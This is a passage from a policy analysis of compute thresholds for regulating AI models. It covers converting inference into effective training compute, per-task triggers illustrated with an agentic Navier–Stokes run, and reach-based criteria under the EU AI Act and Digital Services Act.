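Pre-training loss, the error a model makes in predicting text, would have a similar weakness. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace their development partly by this measure. Unlike a count of FLOP, loss reflects improvements in pre-training methods. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It doesn't depend on inference either, so a model has the same pre-training loss whether it later reasons for a thousand tokens or 50 million.

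The reporting rule in Anthropic's framework does more to cover small models than the framework's compute threshold does. Covered developers must include every model they offer to outsiders in their regular risk reports, regardless of training compute. A company with one large model would therefore have to assess the risks of its smaller reasoning models too, which the state acts don't require. Like the state acts, the framework doesn't specify how much inference compute the assessments should use.

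A training-compute threshold, however low, does not apply to a firm that trains no models. A company that builds an agent on a rented model would therefore have no duties under either federal proposal.

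## Pistillo and Villalobos: converting inference into training compute

Lowering a training threshold still leaves inference uncounted. A developer can keep a model just below the new threshold and let it reason for as long as customers will pay. A combined threshold would instead raise a model's compute figure to reflect the inference it uses. Pistillo and Villalobos make the most detailed proposal of this kind in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They treat heavy inference as one of four ways to build a capable model below a threshold, along with fine-tuning, reusing an existing model (for example by distillation) and enlarging an existing model.

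### Why simple addition fails

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have about 90 billion parameters if it were sized to make the best use of that compute. Generating a 500-token reply would take it about 10^14 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.0000000001 × 10^24 FLOP. Even a hacking attempt of 50 million tokens would add only 0.001 per cent. As Ord points out, a model answering a single question could write trillions of tokens before the total changed noticeably.

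Counting all inference over a model's lifetime has the opposite problem, because the total mainly measures popularity. This model would pass the European threshold in 90 days if it produced a billion ordinary replies a day, but in 900 days if it made a thousand hacking attempts a day using 50 million tokens each.

A total of this kind makes sense as a measure of output. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* uses one to compare ways of getting more work from AI, such as running twice as many copies of a model. But a threshold is meant to reflect how hard a task the model can do, and performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so adding orders of magnitude is more sensible than adding FLOP.

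### The conversion rule

Pistillo and Villalobos count the inference compute used for one request and compare it with a baseline, the normal amount for a model with that much training compute. They set the baseline at the square root of the training compute or slightly less. The square root comes from the standard way of scaling models, which increases parameters and training tokens by the same factor. A hundred times more training compute then means ten times more parameters, and so ten times more compute to run the model. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, they give a baseline of about 10^11 FLOP.

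The rule converts any excess over the baseline into a credit, also in orders of magnitude:

- excess = log10(inference compute per request ÷ baseline)
- effective training compute = training compute × 10^credit

An excess of two to three orders of magnitude in inference compute raises a model's effective training compute by about two orders of magnitude. Beyond that, performance usually levels off, except in mathematics and programming, where an excess of five to six orders of magnitude raises effective training compute by three to four. A model would be covered if its effective training compute exceeded the law's existing threshold.

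Suppose the model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10^14 FLOP for a request. That is three orders of magnitude above the baseline, which gives a credit of two orders of magnitude. The model's effective training compute is then 10^24 × 10^2 = 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold.

The paper's example uses 10^15 FLOP for the request but mistakenly gives the excess as three orders of magnitude instead of four. Pistillo and Villalobos probably meant 10^14, the figure they use for three orders of excess earlier in the paper. On the general scale, the credit for four orders of excess is still about two orders, so the result remains 10^26. If the credit kept growing by two orders for every three of excess, the result would be about 5 × 10^26.

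### A baseline of one token

A more serious problem is that the baseline of 10^11 FLOP is too low. A model with 90 billion parameters uses about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the baseline isn't enough to generate even one. An ordinary 500-token reply takes about 10^14 FLOP, which the corrected example treats as heavy use. The rule would therefore treat a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as if it had been trained with 10^26 once it wrote a reply of that length.

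The error seems to come from two meanings of "inference". Pistillo and Villalobos derive the baseline from the compute needed per token but apply it to a whole request. In their 2023 study of the trade-off, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a single GPT-3 inference takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so that is the compute needed for one token.

The problem is the same for models of other sizes. The baseline and the compute used for a reply grow together, so an ordinary reply is always about three orders of magnitude above the baseline. Read literally, the rule gives every chatbot a credit of two orders of magnitude, which has the same effect as cutting the thresholds a hundredfold, to 10^23 in Europe and 10^24 in the United States. The European Commission already uses 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so almost every general-purpose model would be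 presumed to pose systemic risk.

A simple fix is to set the baseline at the amount of compute used for an ordinary reply. The table shows the results of applying both baselines to the 10^24 FLOP model. The calculations assume that every three orders of magnitude of inference compute above the baseline count as two orders of magnitude of extra training compute, up to two orders in general and four for mathematics and code.

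| Work | Tokens | Effective compute, baseline of 10^11, general | Effective compute, baseline of 10^14, general | Effective compute, baseline of 10^14, mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 500 | 10^26 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Long reasoned answer | 10,000 | 10^26 | 7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Agent run | 1 million | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Long hacking attempt | 50 million | 10^26 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |

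With the repaired baseline, the model crosses the European threshold when it uses about 16,000 tokens on a task. That cutoff is plausible, but it depends on the reference length chosen for an ordinary reply. If that length were 2,000 tokens instead of 500, the model would cross at about 63,000.

The law would also have to fix the reference length permanently. If "normal" meant the typical length that year, the baseline would rise as long reasoning became common, and the excess would disappear. The law would need a rule for input tokens too. A model that reads a 200,000-token document and writes a short summary uses a lot of compute without reasoning for long, so counting only generated tokens would be better.

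The baseline should also use the model's actual size instead of the square root of its training compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds that model size relative to the compute-optimal size halves about every 15 months. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model that beat a 405-billion-parameter one at mathematics is about a twelfth of the compute-optimal size for its training compute. A square-root baseline would let it write about twelve times as many tokens as a compute-optimal model before any counted as excess. If the baseline is 500 tokens at the model's own FLOP per token, the FLOP per token cancels out, and the excess in orders of magnitude is log10(tokens / 500).

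### Which setting counts

Pistillo and Villalobos refer to the inference compute that a developer "uses", but most services let customers choose how much to use. Ansari notes, for instance, that Google's Gemini 3 models have four thinking levels, from minimal to high. A law could count the compute used at the default setting, the compute used at the highest available setting, or the most compute that anyone has used.

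The default setting is easy to establish, but a developer could keep it low and sell longer reasoning as an option. The most compute anyone has used is closer to the real risk, but nobody knows it until the model is in use, and one customer's unusually long job could bring the model under the law. For a model that the developer hosts, the highest setting on offer is the best of the three measures, because the developer chooses it and knows it before release, and someone planning an attack would probably select it. Open-weight models, however, have no highest setting.

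Customers can also get around a limit on each request by sending many requests. An agent might complete a 10-million-token job in 1,000 requests of 10,000 tokens. The excess is 4.3 orders of magnitude for the whole job and 1.3 for each request. Pistillo and Villalobos's evidence comes from repeated sampling. In one of their mathematics examples, taking ten times as many samples helped as much as training with five times the compute. If each sample were a separate request, their rule would count no increase.

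A workable rule would therefore have to count all the compute used for a job. That is hard when another company's software divides up the work, because the model's developer may see only what look like unrelated requests.

### Mathematics, code and everything else

The separate scale for mathematics and code lets the credit grow for longer, but not faster. An excess of five to six orders of magnitude gives a credit of three to four, or 0.5 to 0.8 orders of training compute for each order of inference, compared with 0.7 to 1 on the general scale. A threshold applies to a whole model, however, and most general-purpose models can both write code and give medical advice. If the law used the longer scale for any model that can program, the general scale would almost never apply, while using the general scale for all of them would undercount the inference compute used for hacking.

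The choice of rate determines whether the small Llama model exceeds the European threshold. The model was trained with 1.62 × 10^23 FLOP and generated roughly 100 times as many tokens as the large model, or two orders of magnitude more. If the rule credits those extra tokens as two orders of magnitude of training compute, the small model's effective training compute is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. If that credit requires three orders of magnitude more tokens, the figure is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Both estimates are too low for this task, because the small model outscored one trained with 3.65 × 10^25 FLOP. On the HealthBench medical test, by contrast, the rule would give a credit of almost two orders of magnitude for extra tokens that made almost no difference.

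The rate also varies with the size of the model. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. Pistillo and Villalobos describe their example as purely illustrative and acknowledge that the exchange rate may differ between tasks, which is a reasonable caveat for a research paper, but a law would need a single exchange rate.

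### Cost and the number of models

Pistillo and Villalobos question whether avoiding a threshold in this way is worth the cost, because it makes every answer more expensive.

By their figures, the 10^24 FLOP model might need 1,000 times its ordinary inference compute, or 10^17 FLOP per task, to match a 10^26 FLOP model. The larger model would need about 10^15 FLOP for an ordinary reply. The developer therefore uses 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP less in training but 9.9 × 10^16 FLOP more on each task, which cancels the saving after roughly a billion tasks. A popular chatbot could reach that number in a day, so using a smaller model with more inference compute is a poor way for a mass-market service to avoid regulation. A specialised tool that handles a few thousand tasks a day would take centuries to reach it.

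The cost is also falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the burden may not last, because the price of any given level of capability drops quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used benchmark falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimates vary enormously. At that rate, a task that costs 100 times too much today would be affordable in about 13 months. Larger models also get cheaper to run, so doing the task with the smaller model may still cost more than using a larger one.

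The second doubt is about how many models regulators would have to watch. With a credit of three to four orders of magnitude for mathematics and code, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover models trained with as little as 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP but hundreds above 10^23, and there must be many more now.

Most of these models would never run at a million times their ordinary inference compute. If the law counted the highest inference setting a developer offers, the developer of a small model could avoid coverage by limiting the tokens per job. Regulators would then only need to look at small models with very high limits. They still couldn't narrow their search this way for open-weight models, which make up many of the small ones.

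### Other ways to combine the two

Ord's rule of thumb is a similar conversion, but it doesn't cap the credit for inference. It counts each order of magnitude of inference compute as 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. Ord offered it as a way to estimate capability, not as a legal test, and warned that relying on such formulas could hide how much the benefit of inference depends on the task.

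*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that policymakers use a weighted sum of logarithms:

- combined score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

This needs no baseline, because all the inference counts. But the paper gives no values for the weights a and b, and the score can't be compared with existing thresholds. With base-10 logarithms and Ord's rate (a = 1 and b = 0.7), a 10^26 model that uses 10^15 FLOP for an ordinary reply scores 36.5. If a legislature made that the threshold, the 10^24 model would reach it at about 3.6 million tokens per task. The repaired version of Pistillo and Villalobos's rule puts the same model at 10^26 after 500,000 tokens. The weighted sum also has no maximum, so enough inference would give any model a high score, including one that can't solve a hard problem however long it runs.

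All these formulas start from training compute, which has become a less consistent measure of ability because a little reasoning training can add so much. Epoch AI recommends research into better compute measures but doesn't propose one.

A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, avoided the need for exchange rates. It covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have accounted for better algorithms without a formula. But the draft set no inference budget for the benchmarks, so whether a model was covered could have depended on how long the tester let it reason. The final bill left this test out.

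Proposals for international agreements haven't adopted a combined figure either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. These limits apply separately to training compute, post-training compute and processing speed.

### Ord's objections

Ord argued in February 2025 that adding deployment inference to a threshold would cause serious problems. Existing thresholds are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", but a combined figure would depend on how people use the model.

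This is a strong objection to counting the most compute anyone has used, since a customer's choice would then change the model's legal status. It is much weaker if the law counts the highest setting on offer, because that is a feature of the product. Many countries similarly base lorry drivers' licence requirements on the vehicle's maximum permitted weight rather than its load. For open-weight models the objection remains strong, because the people who download a model decide how long to run it. Ord left the argument out of the October 2025 version of the essay, where he instead asks regulators to consider inference when they assess a model's risks.

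Ord also considered a simpler rule with two thresholds. It would cover all models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, if their post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. He objected that this would add complexity and make it less clear which models are covered. Most leading models now have such post-training, so coverage would be clearer than he feared, but the lower threshold would apply to nearly all of them.

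The two-threshold rule is also much simpler than Pistillo and Villalobos's formula, and for many models it gives the same answer. With the repaired baseline, a model receives the full general credit of two orders of magnitude at 500,000 tokens per task, which is less than many agent runs use. For a model sold for such runs, the formula only lowers the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^24. A legislature could write 10^24 into the law without measuring inference.

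The formula's one advantage over a lower threshold is that a developer can avoid the extra duties by limiting how long its model runs. But a credit of two orders of magnitude is more than the evidence supports for most kinds of work. A credit of one order of magnitude would have the same effect as Anthropic's threshold of 10^25.

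## Triggers based on compute per task

A conversion formula uses a model's compute per request only to calculate a figure for training compute. A law could instead attach duties directly to the FLOP that a system uses on one task, or to the maximum that the developer allows per task.

No law sets a trigger based on compute per task, and neither does any of the bills discussed so far. The closest is the EU's Code of Practice, which suggests retesting a model at points that its developer may define by inference compute. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* called the lack of any comprehensive framework for governing inference compute an increasingly urgent gap. Researchers have proposed several partial rules, but only one includes numbers.

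### Proposals for a per-task rule

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is an essay from the Future of Life Institute about how to prevent superintelligence. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes that governments ban any AI output that takes more than 10^27 FLOP to produce, and any system that runs faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report their compute above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Developers whose systems stay at or below a tenth of the caps could avoid strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it wasn't at fault.

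In practice, the cap of 10^27 FLOP limits training and does little to restrict inference on a single task. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* count the compute used to train every model involved toward each output's total. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would still have 9 × 10^26 FLOP left for every output, enough for 4,500 trillion tokens if it has 100 billion active parameters. The speed limit does restrict inference, but only loosely, since it would allow 10 million copies of that model to work on the same job at 50 tokens a second each.

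In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) proposes that cloud providers watch for heavy inference. If the inference compute spent on a model exceeded its training compute by an unspecified margin, the provider would tell the regulator, which could then investigate. Authorised uses and trusted customers would be exempt. Even with no margin, the trigger would be very high, because a customer would have to process three times as many tokens as the model saw in training before inference compute overtook training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 45 trillion tokens, about what Google's whole API handled in a day in October 2026. Providers would therefore mostly report popular services. To catch a single task, the trigger would have to be set at a small fraction of training compute.

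In the position paper *The Inference Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Caparelli Piochi proposes duties without a threshold. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that customers can set for one call to the model, and run their dangerous-capability tests at that budget. For high-risk uses, they would also keep the model's full reasoning for auditors. The EU could add these duties to the Code of Practice as technical annexes. The paper's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, roughly a third of the European threshold.

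The testing duty is the most useful part, because the Code doesn't say how many tokens a test should allow. But the declared budget covers only one call, and as Caparelli Piochi points out, an agent can make hundreds of calls for one task. The tests would have to allow for the tokens used across all of those calls.

In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies' internal policies could require extra review before deploying a model with extended reasoning, but they don't say how long "extended" is. They also write that testers would do better to ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time than what the model can do at its absolute limit. A legislature could likewise base a per-task number on the resources a plausible attacker would have.

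### How much compute the Navier–Stokes run used

The largest tasks show how high such a number could go. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group of agents that solved the problem had about 10,000 members working at once. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started, and the work on this problem took about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size. Assuming 100 billion active parameters, each token took 2 × 10^11 FLOP:

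- 130 billion tokens × 2 × 10^11 FLOP = 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is nearly 400 times below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Someone who knew only the number of agents and the hours they ran would get a similar answer. At an assumed 50 tokens a second each, 10,000 agents would write 158 billion tokens in 88 hours. That would take 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 300 times below the threshold.

The true figure is probably higher. OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so it may have far more than 100 billion active parameters. The estimate also leaves out everything the agents read, including one another's 2.7 million messages. If the model had a trillion active parameters and processed ten tokens of input for each token it wrote, the total would be 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still less than a third of the threshold.

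The cost gives a rough check. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars". At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations, $2 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^24, the same as the high estimate. But the executives may have meant what a customer would pay. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share $6.5 million. Those prices include OpenAI's margin, so they are a poor basis for estimating FLOP.

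### Where a per-task number would have to lie

A per-task threshold of 10^25 would not have covered a job that solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. Lawmakers would need to set the threshold at about 10^22 to be reasonably sure of covering it.

Even that would miss similar results. During the same project, nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. If they wrote at the same average speed as the Navier–Stokes agents, about 41 tokens a second, they used about 740 million tokens, or 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute the Navier–Stokes agents used.

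| Threshold per task, in FLOP | Equivalent in tokens, at 100 billion active parameters | Work it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 50 trillion | None of these examples |
| 10^22 | 50 billion | The Navier–Stokes run |
| 10^20 | 500 million | Also the Euler run and software jobs of a billion tokens |
| 10^19 | 50 million | Also a hacking attempt at AISI's largest budget |
| 10^17 | 500,000 | Also an agent run of a million tokens |

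The table shows why one threshold can't serve every purpose. A threshold of 10^22 would affect very few projects, because reaching it takes 50 billion output tokens, which cost $2.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's prices. It could trigger a duty to notify the government of exceptionally large research efforts, including attempts to automate AI research. It would do nothing about hacking, because an attempt that costs about $10 can already be dangerous.

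A threshold low enough to cover that attempt would also cover much ordinary programming, since a week of software work can take billions of tokens. Monitoring inference for unusual spikes could in principle reveal someone using AI to search for vulnerabilities in code, but Goemans and colleagues aren't sure that such misuse needs enough compute to stand out, and Caputo has the same worry. A lower threshold for hacking alone, like the lower one for biological models in Biden's executive order, would avoid burdening other programmers, but somebody would have to find out what each job was for.

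### What counts as one task

The figure of 130 billion tokens also depends on where the task begins and ends. OpenAI first set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. After the Euler result, it moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It switched them to a newer version of the model partway through and used its coding agent, Codex, to combine the most useful findings from different groups. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form a computer could check.

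If the whole project is one task, that task used 300 billion tokens, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If each of the 10,000 agents had its own task, each task used about 13 million tokens, or 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 20,000, and a company that wanted to stay below a threshold would count each agent's work as a separate task.

Aguirre offers the most careful definition, in which the compute behind an output includes every computation that could have changed it. If an AI model produced any of the inputs, the compute behind those inputs counts too, and so on back to a point where a human made a significant change. This definition works well for sub-agents, whose work counts if it could have affected the result, and for parallel samples. When software picks the best of 1,000 answers, all 1,000 count, because a different result in any of them could have changed the choice.

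The definition is weaker where people are involved. Aguirre doesn't count trial models that developers discard using human judgment. If a person read 1,000 answers and chose one, the same reasoning would exempt the other 999. Retries raise a similar problem. An agent that fails, works out why and tries again is clearly still on the same task, but if a user sees the failure, rewrites the instructions and starts again, the change may be significant enough to reset the count.

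Memory creates the opposite problem. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and any of those notes could affect later work. If an assistant had worked for a company for a year, that year's compute would count toward each new task, and even answering an email could eventually cross the threshold. Read literally, the definition also includes the compute behind any AI-written web page that an agent consults, which nobody could calculate.

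Compute is in principle easier to count for products that combine several models, because FLOP from different models can be added together. But the models may belong to different companies, none of which sees the whole job. A user can deliberately create the same problem by splitting the work among many accounts, a tactic Ansari includes among the threats from users.

A law would need a cruder definition that companies can apply. It could count all the compute a system uses in response to one instruction from a customer, including sub-agents, retries and discarded samples, within a fixed period such as 30 days. Follow-up instructions on the same project would count as part of the same task. The time limit would stop the count from growing forever in systems that keep memory, but it would miss very slow projects. A separate clause could ban splitting a job to stay below the threshold, as American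 banking law does for cash deposits. The ban wouldn't stop a determined criminal, but it would prevent companies from openly designing products around the limit.

### Who would bear the duty

The developer is the only party responsible for training, but at the inference stage Ansari distinguishes between developers, deployers (who build products on a model), end users, and people who fine-tune the model or build software around it. Each knows something different about a task. The developer knows how many FLOP a token takes and sets the limit on each request. But when another firm's software divides up the work, the developer may see only thousands of unconnected requests, while that firm sees the whole job. Only the user knows what the job is for and whether other accounts are also working on it.

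The developer should test the model at the largest budget it allows, because one company can then do the work once for everybody. A duty to report very large jobs fits the deployer better. Goemans and colleagues likewise think that the provider of a coding assistant or general-purpose agent should take some responsibility if the product is much more capable than the underlying model. They add that most products aren't, and that the few that are can be hard to find. A per-task threshold could help find them, because a company that lets its agents spend 10^20 FLOP on a job would have to report this, while the maker of a language-learning app wouldn't.

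Ordinary users are poorly suited to a reporting duty because they rarely know how much compute a request takes. But with open-weight models, the user may also be the deployer, and in that case nobody else can report. Caparelli Piochi would settle for requiring developers of these models to disclose a reasoning budget in the model card, the document that describes a model. This disclosure helps testers but doesn't limit anyone.

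In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user of an unreleased model that was still in training, so a rule about the budgets available to customers would not have applied. A per-task rule has to include a company's internal use, or it will miss some of the largest tasks.

### Ord's two-tier rule

Ord's two-threshold rule doesn't need a definition of a task, because it depends on what the developer trained the model to do rather than on how much inference compute anyone uses. It would cover all models pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as models above a lower threshold whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. Ord gives 10^24 FLOP only as an example of the lower threshold.

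The lower tier would cover DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which are both below even the European threshold. Gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to the estimates that Ruiloba Portilla uses. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, at about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, would fall outside the tier.

The hard part is proving that a model has had the relevant post-training. Training records are the most direct evidence, since they would show whether the developer used reinforcement learning on long reasoning or fine-tuned the model on another model's reasoning. The amount of post-training compute is a poor test. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's 800,000 solutions would take about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, if the solutions averaged 10,000 tokens and the model saw each one once. Ruiloba Portilla notes that the treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has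 a separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. That is about 300 times the compute this fine-tuning would take, so the limit would not catch it.

A regulator could also look at how the developer sells the model. Offering several levels of reasoning effort or billing for reasoning tokens is strong evidence that the developer built the model for long reasoning. Alternatively, the regulator could test the model directly by giving it the same problems with a limit of 1,000 tokens each and then 100,000, and checking whether its score rises by more than a fixed amount.

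Such a test would have to specify the method. Search guided by a second model more than doubled the small Llama model's score on competition mathematics, although the Llama model had no special training for long reasoning. The test also happens after training, so a developer can't use it to find out beforehand whether the law will apply.

This uncertainty is why Ord objected that the rule would leave "fewer bright lines". The lower number is as clear as the higher one, so only the condition about post-training makes the rule less clear.

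The law could use a presumption like the one in the EU's AI Act. It could presume that any model above the lower threshold that reasons at length before answering is covered, unless the developer shows that the model gains little from extra tokens. Most developers could still plan ahead, because they know before training whether they intend to build a reasoning model.

Open-weight models would remain a problem. Suppose a developer releases a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and no reasoning training. Someone else could cheaply add reasoning training, and would then be responsible for a model they had changed only slightly and might not be able to test properly.

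The lower threshold also covers many more developers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, which a university or a small company can afford. A legislature could exempt small organisations, as Anthropic's framework does, or set the lower tier at 10^25 FLOP. A 10^25 tier fits the evidence on reasoning tests better, but it would leave out DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

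## Triggers based on total serving volume

A law could also ignore individual tasks and count all the inference a model performs for everyone over a month or a year. None of the laws and bills discussed so far sets such a trigger, although several laws elsewhere count a service's users. Aggregate inference compute is the product of four numbers:

- aggregate inference compute = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × FLOP per token

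The total compute used to serve a model depends on how many people use it, how often they use it, how long it reasons, and how large it is. Only the last two have much to do with ability, and the total doesn't show which of the four is large. A thousand times more users raises it as much as a thousand times more reasoning on every task. The total therefore measures a model's reach and how much people depend on it, but reveals little about the hardest thing the model can do.

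### A billion light users and five laboratories

Suppose a free chatbot runs on a small model with 5 billion active parameters and has a billion users. Each user gets two 500-token replies a day, and the chatbot earns 10 cents per user a month from advertising. Another company has a model with a trillion active parameters and rents it only to five laboratories. Their 500 researchers run 50 jobs a month of a billion tokens each and pay $50 per million tokens, about the price of GPT-6 Astra.

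| Monthly total | Small chatbot | Laboratory model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 500 | 2 million to 1 |
| Tokens | 30 trillion | 50 billion | 600 to 1 |
| Revenue | $100 million | $2.5 million | 40 to 1 |
| FLOP | 3 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 3 to 1 |

The chatbot ranks higher on all four measures, although the laboratory model is far more likely to be dangerous. FLOP comes closest to reversing the order because it is the only one of the four that accounts for model size. Compute per task would reverse the order, because one laboratory job takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP, 400 million times the 5 × 10^12 FLOP used for one chatbot reply.

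Lowering an aggregate threshold until it covers the laboratories doesn't help much. At 10^23 FLOP a month, it would also cover any chatbot that serves 17 million equally light users with a model of 100 billion active parameters. A regulator would have to pick out dangerous research from a long list of popular consumer products.

### The Joint Research Centre's study of reach

For some risks, popularity is the right thing to measure. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) set out how the EU could measure it. They wrote the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in the same series as Erben and colleagues' study of training compute. It doesn't represent the Commission's position.

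They define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a given model by giving it input and getting a response. Typing a question into a chatbot or sending documents to a model through an API counts, but reading an article that a model wrote or having a spam filter sort one's email doesn't. If such indirect exposure counted, almost everyone on the internet would be within reach of every major model, and the figure would be useless for telling models apart.

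The risks they have in mind come mostly from bias. A chatbot influences what its users read and how it is framed, which can gradually change their beliefs. The effect on one person may be trivial, but the same slant across millions of people could shift public opinion. Their examples include models that tend to argue against AI regulation, reinforce gender stereotypes in stories, spread American cultural norms or misinform people about climate change.

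These risks don't require an especially capable model. Röttger and colleagues think reach alone couldn't plausibly cause a catastrophe, so the risks are probably less severe than those of frontier capabilities. But they think the harms are almost certainly happening already, because people use these models so widely. The harms come from ordinary use, whereas deliberate misuse is more of a concern with advanced capabilities.

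The study proposes three monthly counts for each model:

- registered users who send it more than some number of requests through a website or app
- internet addresses that do the same without registering
- customers who make more than some number of requests through an API

The minimum number of requests would be above one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. The proposal does not use compute or tokens. The closest measure Röttger and colleagues considered was the number of API requests, which they rejected because one user may make a great many. They also rejected downloads and social media mentions, because these show popularity rather than use, and surveys, because few people know which version of a model they are talking to.

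The API count can understate the number of users, because one API customer may be a company whose app has a million users. The proposal therefore requires such companies to report their own users too. This would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

They don't suggest an exact threshold because there are hardly any public figures on how many Europeans use each model. They expect reporting to apply to companies with at least a few thousand users, which would cover hundreds of companies. They expect a model's reach to matter legally only when it has millions of users. Reporting could start several months before regulators set the numbers.

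Counting each model separately creates a problem that the study doesn't resolve. Suppose the threshold is 20 million European users, and a company divides its chatbot's 60 million European users equally among four versions of its model. Each version has 15 million users, so none crosses the threshold, even if all four share the same bias. Companies replace and combine models so often that they could end up in this position without trying to avoid the rule.

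### Annex XIII and the Digital Services Act

The European Commission can already consider reach when it decides whether to designate a model below the training-compute threshold. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists two criteria that concern reach. One is high impact on the EU's internal market due to reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

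The figure of 10,000 is low for a popular API. Every customer counts equally, whatever its size or line of work, so a model that 9,000 banks and hospitals relied on would not meet it. Meeting it doesn't automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class, because the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria before deciding.

It is unclear whether reach alone could justify that decision. Röttger and colleagues think the Act allows reach to be a factor, and cite recital 111, which mentions models with high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The recital's full text, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, adds that thresholds could take account of the number of users a model may affect. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. An article carries more weight than a recital,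 so a company with a popular but weak model would have a good argument against designation.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, relies much more directly on user numbers. A service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can be given additional duties. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in this group, DW reported. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* explains that ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web to answer questions.

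OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the new duties. It must assess and reduce risks to minors, elections, public security and users' mental well-being, among others. It must also pay for independent audits and give outside researchers access to data. These duties are far better suited to the risks of wide use that Röttger and colleagues describe than protection against model theft would be.

OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, but this includes only people who used ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The Commission hasn't designated the chat function in its own right, though Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess it as a "related system". A chatbot that never searched the web might not qualify as a search engine, however many people used it.

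Companies also supply their own figures. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes these figures without endorsing the companies' methods. A service can leave the group if its audience shrinks, as the adult site Stripchat did in 2025.

The Digital Services Act applies to a service, whichever models it runs on. A chatbot with 60 million users is therefore counted as a whole, even if its users are split across four versions with 15 million each. For risks that come from wide use, it is usually better to count users by service than by model.

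### Users, tokens, FLOP or revenue

The best unit depends on what the duty is for.

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How many people a model could influence | How much each person relies on it, and agents that work without people |
| Tokens | How much text a model processes | The size of the model and the value of the work |
| FLOP | How much computing the service takes | Gains in efficiency |
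| Revenue | What customers pay, and what the company can afford | Free services, internal use and most use of open-weight models |

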